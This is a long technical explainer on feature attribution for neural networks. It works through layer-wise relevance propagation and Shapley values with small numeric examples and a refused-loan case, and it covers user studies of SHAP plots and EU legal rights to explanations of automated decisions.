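# What layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley values can and cannot tell us about a neural network

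## What it means to attribute a network's output to its inputs

Feature attribution methods aim to explain a trained machine-learning model's output for a given input by assigning each part of the input a number meant to express how much it contributed. These parts, called features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. For a photograph that a network classifies as "boat", the result is one number per pixel, usually shown as colours in an image called a heatmap. Two of the best-known approaches are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network to the inputs. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the change in output when a feature is added over the orders in which features could be added.

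People want attributions because a network can score well on its test data by exploiting an accident of data collection. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of tissue images that contain artefacts of image quality or labelling. These artefacts are unrelated to the disease, but a model can still learn to diagnose from them. Accuracy on similar images will not reveal the problem, but looking at which pixels drove the diagnosis might.

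### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a score f(x). It computes the score through several layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at bends.

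A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One can read a logit as the amount of evidence for its class. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using logits to generate images that a network would place firmly in a chosen class. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of about 0.73. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises that probability to about 0.95, although the evidence for the first class has not changed.

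The gradient of f at the point x is a list of d slopes, one for each feature. The i-th entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass.

### Explanations, attributions and baselines

LRP and Shapley values are post-hoc methods, which means they are applied to a finished model without changing it. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) contrasts this with building interpretability into the model's structure from the start.

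Post-hoc explanations can be global or local. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates f well over the whole region of intended use, and a local one as a simple model that does so within some distance r of a single input. Another global approach is to search for the input that gives the highest score for a class. Samek and colleagues point out that such a prototype is of little use for finding out what counted for or against a particular case near the decision boundary. In their local example, a small network predicted low strength for a sample of concrete. The sample's low cement content and young age lowered the prediction, and its large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset this effect.

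An attribution is one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the word only for splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals ("with a higher income the loan would have gone through") are other kinds of explanation.

Measuring an input's contribution requires a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from how people assign blame: they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Every input to a network must have a numerical value, so the analyst has to choose values to represent absence, called the baseline x′. For images, the baseline is often a black picture, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode a word. Analysts can also use the average of the data as the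 baseline, or use many real inputs as baselines and average the results.

Given a baseline, many methods aim for completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference in output:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is also called efficiency, summation to delta or local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, for example to set insurance premiums, and not only to pick the top label.

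### Three simple procedures

Three elementary procedures serve as reference points for everything more elaborate:

- The gradient procedure takes the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ itself as the attribution of feature i.
- Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Occlusion replaces feature i with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output fell.

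The gradient and gradient times input measure different things, and they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose somebody puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), so most of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first. Both rankings are right, because the gradient is about what to change and gradient times input is about where the present total came from.

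For a real network, the gradient can also be erratic. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score did. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it requires running the network again for every feature, and on images the result depends on the size of the area covered each time. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over a picture, only the bigger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

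### A linear model, worked through

For the function f = 2x₁ − x₂, the output is 4 at the input (3, 2) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so attribution divides a difference of 4 between x₁ and x₂.

The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so gradient times input gives 2 · 3 = 6 for x₁ and −1 · 2 = −2 for x₂. Occlusion scores each input by how much the output falls when that input is set to 0. The output falls by 6, from 4 to −2, when x₁ is set to 0, and rises by 2, from 4 to 6, when x₂ is, so the scores are again 6 and −2. Basic LRP divides the output of 4 in proportion to the weighted inputs, 6 and −2. These already sum to 4, so they are the attributions. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be moved from baseline to actual value. The output runs 0, 6, 4 if x₁ moves first and 0, −2, 4 if x₂ does. In both orders x₁ adds 6 and x₂ adds −2, so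 these are the Shapley values.

The methods agree because moving x₁ from 0 to 3 adds 6 whatever the value of x₂, and the slope is the same at every point along the way. A method can therefore use the slope at the input, a single jump, or an average of jumps and get the same attribution.

Completeness alone does not determine this answer. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), where they warn against a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Here that rule would give 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The sum is still 4, but x₂ gets a positive number even though it lowers the output.

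The methods must also share a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the averages are 2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The output at that baseline is −1, so the difference to explain is now 5, and the contributions become 2 and 3. The contribution of x₂ is now positive because its value of 2 subtracts less from the output than its average of 5 would. Whether the contributions are (6, −2) or (2, 3) therefore depends on the baseline.

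Correlation between features can change the attributions even for a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has an average of zero. If the features are independent, their Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If some are correlated and missing values are filled in with predictions from the known ones, credit moves between the correlated features even though the model is the same.

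### Bends and interactions

Networks are useful because they are nonlinear, but the methods give different attributions for nonlinear functions. The table adds two small nonlinear functions to the linear one, with a baseline of zero for all three.

| Function and input | Change in output | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2) | 4 | 6, −2 | 6, −2 | 6, −2 |
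| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The function in the middle row, which comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns x an attribution of zero, even though x is the only feature and produced the entire change in output. Basic LRP also gives zero because it is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, as Ancona and colleagues proved.

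The minimum of x₁ and x₂, another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, shows an interaction, an effect of two features together that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Raising either feature alone from the baseline doesn't change the output. Occlusion assigns the full unit to each feature, for a total of 2 when there was only 1 to explain. The Shapley value splits the unit evenly. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input and gives the whole unit to x₁, which limits the output because it is the smaller of the two. They concede that preferring one of these last two results to the other seems somewhat subjective. That seems right to me as far as the arithmetic goes, since both results add up to 1 and nothing in the function favors either one.

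Ancona and colleagues explain why a better rule will not remove the difficulty. Ideally, the attributions of any group of features would add up to the drop in output when that group is removed. They proved that gradient times input, basic LRP, occlusion and two related methods meet this ideal for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same attributions. Even three features form seven groups, each with its own effect, but an attribution has only three numbers to represent those effects.

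### From game theory and heatmaps to software

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Using it to explain a model means treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an early version for individual classifications, which sampled subsets of features because there were too many to enumerate.

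Heatmaps grew out of work on classifiers. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the local gradient of the class probability to explain a single decision. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The same year, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across pictures to test whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top label. LRP followed in 2015, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presented gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

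In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LRP, all describe a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. They proposed Shapley values as the common standard, under the name SHAP. They also released code, and *midr* (2025) calls the resulting Python library, shap, the most widely recognised implementation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can be misleading about which features matter, but notes that the tool's popularity keeps growing.

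### The model and the world

All of these numbers describe f. They describe the process that produced the data only to the extent that f resembles that process, and a network can predict well without resembling it closely. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) observes that researchers know their analyses describe a model, yet often imply that the effects they find also hold for the real phenomenon.

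Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. An attribution that describes this model must assign zero to body mass index, because changing it cannot change the output. That zero is correct for the model, but it is not evidence that body mass is unrelated to how long people live.

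Whether an attribution should describe the model or the world depends on the task. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a description of the bank's model, even if that model is odd. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares little about any particular model, since many different models may fit the same measurements about equally well. If two genes rise and fall together, a model that tends to use few features may use only one of them, and the other may be the one that affects the response. Reading an attribution as a cause in the world requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey remark that people rarely state these assumptions and that the data satisfy them even less often.

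## Writing down the question before choosing a method

Someone who asks a bank to explain a refused loan may want to know what counted against them, what they could change, or whether the bank's model predicts well who repays. These questions can have different answers for the same applicant and model. Before picking a method, it helps to write the question down as a quantity that one could in principle calculate.

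### One refused loan

Suppose that a bank scores applications with a network that takes three monthly amounts, in hundreds of euros: the applicant's income I, the typical cost of living C in the applicant's town, and the repayments D on existing debts. Suppose also, unrealistically, that we know the exact function:

f(I, C, D) = min(I − C, 10) − D

The model calculates a score by taking an applicant's income after living costs, capping it at 1,000 euros, and subtracting debt repayments. The bank lends if the score is 0 or more. One applicant has, in hundreds of euros, an income of 34, living costs of 20 and repayments of 12. The model caps the remaining 14 at 10, so the score is −2 and the bank refuses the loan.

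The table lists the main questions people ask about such a model. As before, x′ is the baseline. Y is the true outcome, which here is whether the applicant repays.

| Question | Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| How is this score shared out? | Numbers that add up to f(x) − f(x′) under a stated rule of division | Shapley values; LRP, which divides f(x) itself |
| What happens if I change a feature slightly? | The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | Gradient |
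| What happens if I change it a lot? | The output at many values of xᵢ, with the other features fixed | Rerun the model and plot a response curve |
| Why this output and not that one? | f(x) minus the output for a case that had the other outcome, or the difference between two classes' logits | An attribution method applied to that difference |
| What should I change to get another outcome? | The cheapest permitted change that takes f across the threshold | Counterfactual search |
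| Does the feature carry information about the target? | The statistical dependence between xᵢ and Y | A test of association on data with known outcomes |
| What equation links inputs to output? | A formula that stays within a stated error of f over a stated region | Fit candidate formulas and test them where they disagree |
| Which internal steps produce the output? | The change in output when one overwrites an internal value | Interventions on neurons |

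Dividing the score among the inputs requires a baseline, here an average applicant with an income of 26, living costs of 18 and repayments of 5, whose score is 3. The refused applicant scores 5 less. Debt contributes −7 in every order, because the model simply subtracts it. The higher income adds 2 if it comes before the higher living costs and 4 if it comes after them, and the living costs contribute 0 or −2 in the same two cases. Averaging over the orders gives Shapley values of +3 for income, −1 for living costs and −7 for debt.

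The slopes are 0 for income and living costs, because the applicant already has more left over after living costs than the model counts, and −1 for debt. A rise in income would not change the score, but a large fall would lower it. At an income of 25, the score would drop to −7.

Asking "Why was I refused when my neighbour wasn't?" changes the comparison. If the neighbour has the same income, lives in the same town and repays 9 a month, their score is 1. Debt then explains the whole difference of −3, and the attribution to income is 0 instead of the earlier +3.

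To get the loan, the applicant has to cut repayments by 200 euros a month. No pay rise or move to a cheaper town would be enough. Living costs have an attribution of −1, but an applicant who took that as advice to move would still be refused.

We need repayment records, not just the function, to tell whether a feature carries information about repayment. Suppose the records show that people in expensive towns repay exactly as often as people in cheap ones. The cost of living would then be a suppressor variable, a feature that is uninformative by itself but helps the model correct another feature, in this case income.

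The attributions don't reveal the equation either. A plain weighted sum with weights of 3/8, −1/2 and −1 and no cap on income would produce the same attributions of +3, −1 and −7. To find the cap, someone has to suspect it and raise the income step by step until the score stops changing.

Even the exact equation does not determine the network's internal steps. A network can compute the capped amount as 10 − ReLU(10 − (I − C)) or as (I − C) − ReLU(I − C − 10). The two networks give the same output for every input, so running them on more applicants cannot distinguish them, but forcing the ReLU neuron to zero can. For the refused applicant, this leaves the first network's score unchanged but raises the second's by 4, which is enough for the bank to lend.

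### What people ask in practice

The list above comes from the mathematics, and users of real products may have other questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that existing explanation methods could address and took it to 20 designers of AI products at IBM. The bank has nine categories. Three cover the system's training data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another one, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different prediction, and how to keep the present one. The last is missing from the table above. For the neighbour with the approved loan, the answer is that repayments can rise by 100 euros a month before the bank would refuse.

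When Liao and colleagues matched methods to questions, they put feature attributions and saliency maps only under "why". The interviews suggest that these methods often don't fully answer that question. The designers ranked "why" near the top, but people tended to ask it after a surprising output, when they wanted to know why the system had not done what they expected. One designer, who worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales, said an attribution could link a pair of trousers' poor sales to their boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

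The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which the bank covered 124. Another 22 were too specific to one product to generalise, and the remaining 24 yielded five new kinds of question, including how the system changes over time. This evidence is second-hand, because the designers reported what their users ask, and all the designers worked for one company. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the matching into a design procedure in which users' questions determine which technique is chosen and how it is evaluated.

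### From a question about the world to a quantity

A scientist who uses a model to learn about the world has to start with a question about the phenomenon and also show that the model could be used to answer it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* separates this use from an audit, in which somebody checks the model against known facts or norms and may feed it unrealistic inputs to see how it reacts.

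The paper works through five steps with data on pupils in Portuguese schools. A researcher wants to know how marks in mathematics relate to marks in Portuguese. She first writes this as a quantity, the average mathematics mark Y among pupils with a given Portuguese mark Xₚ, or E[Y | Xₚ]. She then asks whether a perfect model could supply it. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates E[Y | X], the average given all the features, so she can average its predictions over the pupils who share a Portuguese mark:

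E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xₚ ]

The third step applies this calculation to the actual network, which gives a curve called a conditional partial dependence plot. The fourth estimates the curve from a finite set of pupils, and the fifth puts an error band around it. The band was narrow for Portuguese marks between 8 and 17 out of 20 and wide outside that range, mostly because networks trained on different samples gave different results there.

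The second step can also end the inquiry. If the researcher asks whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics marks, even a perfect predictor won't help without further assumptions, because it captures only associations. Some well-defined questions also had no ready-made method when the paper appeared. One was how much worse the prediction for a single case would have been without a given feature. People could easily mistake a Shapley value for this quantity.

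In the loan example, a bank that wants to know how repayment varies with income has to average over the people who actually have each income, with whatever debts and living costs they tend to have. The refused applicant's response curve keeps debts and living costs fixed, so it shows how the model's output for one person changes with income, and it may have a quite different shape.

### Methods without a stated problem

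Many explanation methods began with an algorithm rather than a question. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this makes them circular. If a feature's importance is defined only as whatever the algorithm returns, no result can be wrong. Their example is LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input. Its inventors never defined which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues also argue that axioms don't solve this problem. Requiring that unused features get zero importance is a sensible check, but a method can pass it and still be useless for its intended purpose.

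The charge of circularity applies more to LIME than to the Shapley value. Once the analyst has chosen a value function, the rule for the model's output when only some features are known, the Shapley value is an exact quantity that software can compute correctly or incorrectly. But a correct value can still fail to answer the question that led someone to compute it. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who worries that a clinical model relies on something biologically irrelevant, and a developer who wants to drop unused features. A nonzero attribution for sex may be enough for the developer to keep the feature. The regulator still has to find out whether the model uses sex as evidence of work performance or to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature.

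They propose that researchers first find out what users need to know, then define the problem formally, and only then design a method, analyse it and test it on data with a known answer. Robustness and other refinements come last. They point to work on what a person should change to get another outcome, which defined the task as a search for the smallest interventions in a causal model. This definition showed that a full answer requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which hardly anyone has. This matters in the loan example because an applicant could pay off a bank debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative. D would fall and the bank would lend, but the applicant would be no more able to repay than before.

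*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) has since formally defined feature attribution. Under this definition, an attribution is valid only if the method computes it from unmodified data drawn from the distribution on which the model operates. The usual way of computing SHAP doesn't qualify, because it puts one applicant's values into other people's records and so creates applicants who may not exist. Li and Ting's own method compares how typical a feature value is of cases with the predicted class and of cases with other classes. For the loan, it would compare how common repayments of 12 are among refused and successful applicants. This answers a clear question, but the result isn't a share of the model's score. The definition also leaves "influence" undefined, so it specifies which data a method may use but not what the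 method should measure.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is far too wide for that error rate to explain.

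They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 40 methods between them. Feature attribution was the class named most often, with 24 mentions across 16 techniques. Eighteen respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Fifteen didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good.

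There is still a decent case for general tools, because often nobody has a precise question yet and a quick look at the attributions may suggest one. In the survey, 20 of the 34 used explanations to understand patterns in their data, and 26 found them moderately or significantly helpful, though people who like such tools may have been more likely to respond. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a case where attributions helped reveal that an image classifier was relying on a watermark, which few people would have thought to test for in advance.

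Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a related defence, that theory can follow practice in explainability as it did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, and that explainability has none. This is a good argument against expecting the field to correct itself, but a weaker one against using attributions to look for ideas. Once a heatmap has drawn attention to a watermark, the analyst can test separately whether removing the watermark changes the output. This exploratory use is safe as long as the analyst runs that test.

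### How data scientists read SHAP plots

People don't reliably take that second step. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census records, a model that predicted who earned more than 50,000 dollars, and a set of plots. Five got SHAP plots, and the other six got plots of a generalised additive model, which is easy to draw because it adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so that the predictions jumped at 38.

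Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. One of the others, who was using the additive model, wrote "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it" and concluded that it made sense. A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test and was satisfied when it agreed with SHAP about age, although both were based on the same corrupted data. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six kinds of problem and rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said that it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without a hypothesis.

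A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether they knew what the plots measured. For plots of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis that shows the scores and another 16.4% described it partly accurately. More than half did not understand it at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine both tools, but SHAP users did worse than the others on factual questions about the plots. The two tools explained different models of similar accuracy, so the choice of model may explain part of that difference.

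Kaur and colleagues also showed some participants plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. Those participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other participants did. People who were more experienced or read the plots more accurately tended to give lower ratings. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

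Many of these mistakes come from misidentifying the quantity on the axis. Readers could make the same mistakes with the loan example by taking the +3 for income as a prediction or a slope. The +3 is relative to an average applicant who earns 2,600 euros a month, and a reader who doesn't know that can't interpret it.

### What the law asks for

Lenders in the European Union also have legal duties to explain their decisions, and these duties make some of the questions more relevant than others. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

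The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may meet this duty, but handing over a complex formula does not. Such an explanation answers a question about changes to the input. For the refused applicant, the answer would be that the bank would have lent if the monthly repayments had been 1,000 euros instead of 1,200. A list of Shapley values doesn't contain this information.

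Lenders in the United States have to answer a different question, because they must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and a low score does not count as a reason. A ranking of attributions can change with the baseline, so a lender who uses one to find these reasons has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection right, it applies even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. An explanation of the system's role would also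 have to cover facts outside the function f, such as whether a loan officer can overrule the score.

Whether a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 before December 2027 is unsettled. On its wording, the article already applies, because most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026 and the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right concerns high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The duty that the Court described in C-203/22 does not depend on either date.

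## Running layer-wise relevance propagation and reading the result

LRP answers one version of the question of how to share out a score: how can we pass the output back to the inputs, layer by layer, if every layer has to hand on as much as it receives? The share that arrives at a neuron or a feature is its relevance. LRP starts with the score itself, usually the logit of the predicted class, and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and continues until it reaches the features. Bach and colleagues describe the requirement as a conservation law, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the same total:

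f(x) = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the features

Unlike Shapley values, LRP doesn't need a baseline input. For the refused loan, LRP would divide the score of −2, while the Shapley values divided the −5 difference between that score and an average applicant's. LRP implicitly compares the score with zero, where a classifier is least certain whether the object is there. Positive relevance is supposed to mark evidence for the class, and negative relevance evidence against it.

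Conservation alone barely restricts how relevance is distributed, since a rule that assigned the whole score to the first pixel would satisfy the equation. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as "a set of constraints that the solution should satisfy" and added that algorithms with different results may all be admissible. Someone must therefore choose the rules before LRP can explain an output, and a heatmap published without its rules is hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to unstated choices of this kind.

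### The basic rule, worked by hand

Most rules start from the sum that a neuron computes. For neuron j, this sum zⱼ consists of the terms aᵢwᵢⱼ (output of neuron i below, times its weight) and the bias bⱼ, and the ReLU turns it into the neuron's own output aⱼ. Because zⱼ is a sum, we can divide the relevance of neuron j in proportion to the terms. Neuron i receives a share from every neuron that it feeds into, and its relevance is the total:

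Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A term with the opposite sign to zⱼ receives negative relevance when neuron j has positive relevance. The bias receives a share bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance, and this share doesn't reach any feature. This is one reason the feature relevances often add up only approximately to the score.

Consider a network with two features, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ + h₂

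At the input (2, 1), both hidden neurons have the value 3 and the output is 6. The basic rule then works as follows:

1. The output has a relevance of 6. Each hidden neuron contributed 3 to it, so each receives 3.
2. The sum in h₁ consists of 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.
3. The sum in h₂ consists of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so h₂ passes 4 to x₁ and −1 to x₂.
4. The total is 6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

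The zero for x₂ agrees with the effect of setting x₂ to 0, which lowers h₁ by 1 and raises h₂ by 1, so the output stays at 6. But the network still uses x₂ despite the zero. If x₂ rises to 5, h₂ switches off and the output becomes 7.

Gradient times input also gives (6, 0), since the slopes at this point are 3 and 0. The two methods match in every ReLU network because an active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ. If we write that neuron's relevance as aⱼ times a factor cⱼ, the zⱼ in the basic rule cancels and the relevance of neuron i becomes aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, where the sum runs over the active neurons. Backpropagation computes slopes with the same sum. The basic rule therefore shares the weaknesses of gradient times input, including the erratic slopes of deep networks.

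### Rules for deeper networks

The other rules change how a neuron divides its relevance, partly to address cancellation. Suppose a neuron receives 10 from one input and −9.99 from another. Dividing by their sum, 0.01, turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 1,000 and −999, which could swamp the rest of the heatmap. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 91 and −91. Most of the original relevance disappears, which violates conservation, but the map becomes less noisy because neurons with weak or contradictory inputs pass on little.

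The gamma rule favours positive weights by multiplying them by 1 + γ. The alpha-beta rule scales the positive terms by α and the negative terms by β. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i | What speaks for it | Result at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ | Treats positive and negative terms alike and follows the function closely | 6, 0 |
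| Epsilon | aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) | Limits the damage from cancellation | 3.86, 0 for ε = 1 |
| Gamma | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺), divided by the sum of these terms | Gives smoother maps but keeps some negative evidence | 5.43, 0.57 for γ = 1 |
| Alpha-beta | α times the share of the positive terms, minus β times the share of the negative terms | Lets the user set the weight of negative evidence | 5, 1 for α = 1, β = 0 |

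The ε of 1 is much larger than usual, and it makes 2.14 of the 6 units disappear. The other three results all add up to 6, but they give x₂ different relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-beta rule drops negative terms, so x₂ receives positive relevance for raising h₁ and no negative relevance for lowering h₂. A feature can therefore have positive relevance under this rule even if removing it would raise the score. For example, if the output were h₁ + 2h₂, setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 9 to 10, but x₂ would still have a relevance of 1.

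The Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) are 5.5 and 0.5. LRP's gamma rule gives the same values at this input if γ is 0.75, but at the input (1, 1) γ would have to be 0.5 to match the Shapley values there. So even in this tiny network, no single γ makes LRP reproduce the Shapley values at every input.

Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1 in the alpha-beta rule, while later papers subtract the second term and require α − β = 1, so the same rule may appear with β = −1 or β = 1. The rule also needs both positive and negative terms. With α = 2 and β = 1 in the later notation, h₂ passes 6 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, which adds up to the 3 it received. But h₁ has no negative terms, so a program that leaves out the missing part passes on 6 units when only 3 arrived.

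In practice, people use different rules for different layers. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues reserve the basic rule for simple functions such as the very top layers of an image classifier. They recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture. They argue that in the convolutional layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt, so it makes more sense to assign relevance to groups of pixels. A special rule for the first layer accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass, and a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

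Bach and colleagues divide each relevance map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, so the strongest pixel is always bright red or blue, even if the object isn't in the picture and all the relevances are tiny. Dividing by the largest absolute value across a whole set of images avoids this.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The developers of LRP have tried to derive the rules from a common theory, deep Taylor decomposition. It builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus, for each feature, a slope times a distance. If the function is zero at the reference point x̃, the remaining terms divide up its value:

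f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at x̃

Such a reference point is called a root point. Samek and colleagues explain that expanding a whole deep network around a root point works badly because the network has many root points, few of them resemble real data, and its slopes fluctuate too much. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats a neuron's relevance as its output times a constant, so the function to expand is a single ReLU, which is linear where it is active.

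Different root points lead to different rules. In the worked example, h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ has the value 3, and its root points are the points where x₂ = 2x₁. The table shows how four of them divide the 3.

| Root point for h₂ | Corresponding rule | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Basic | 4, −1 |
| (0.29, 0.57) | Gamma with γ = 1 | 3.43, −0.43 |
| (0.5, 1) | Positive-only | 3, 0 |
| (0.8, 1.6) | Nearest root point | 2.4, 0.6 |

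The last row gives x₂ a positive share although its weight is negative, because x₂ is lower at the input than at the nearest root point, and lowering an input with a negative weight raises the output. Each row compares the input with a different alternative, so the rows measure slightly different things.

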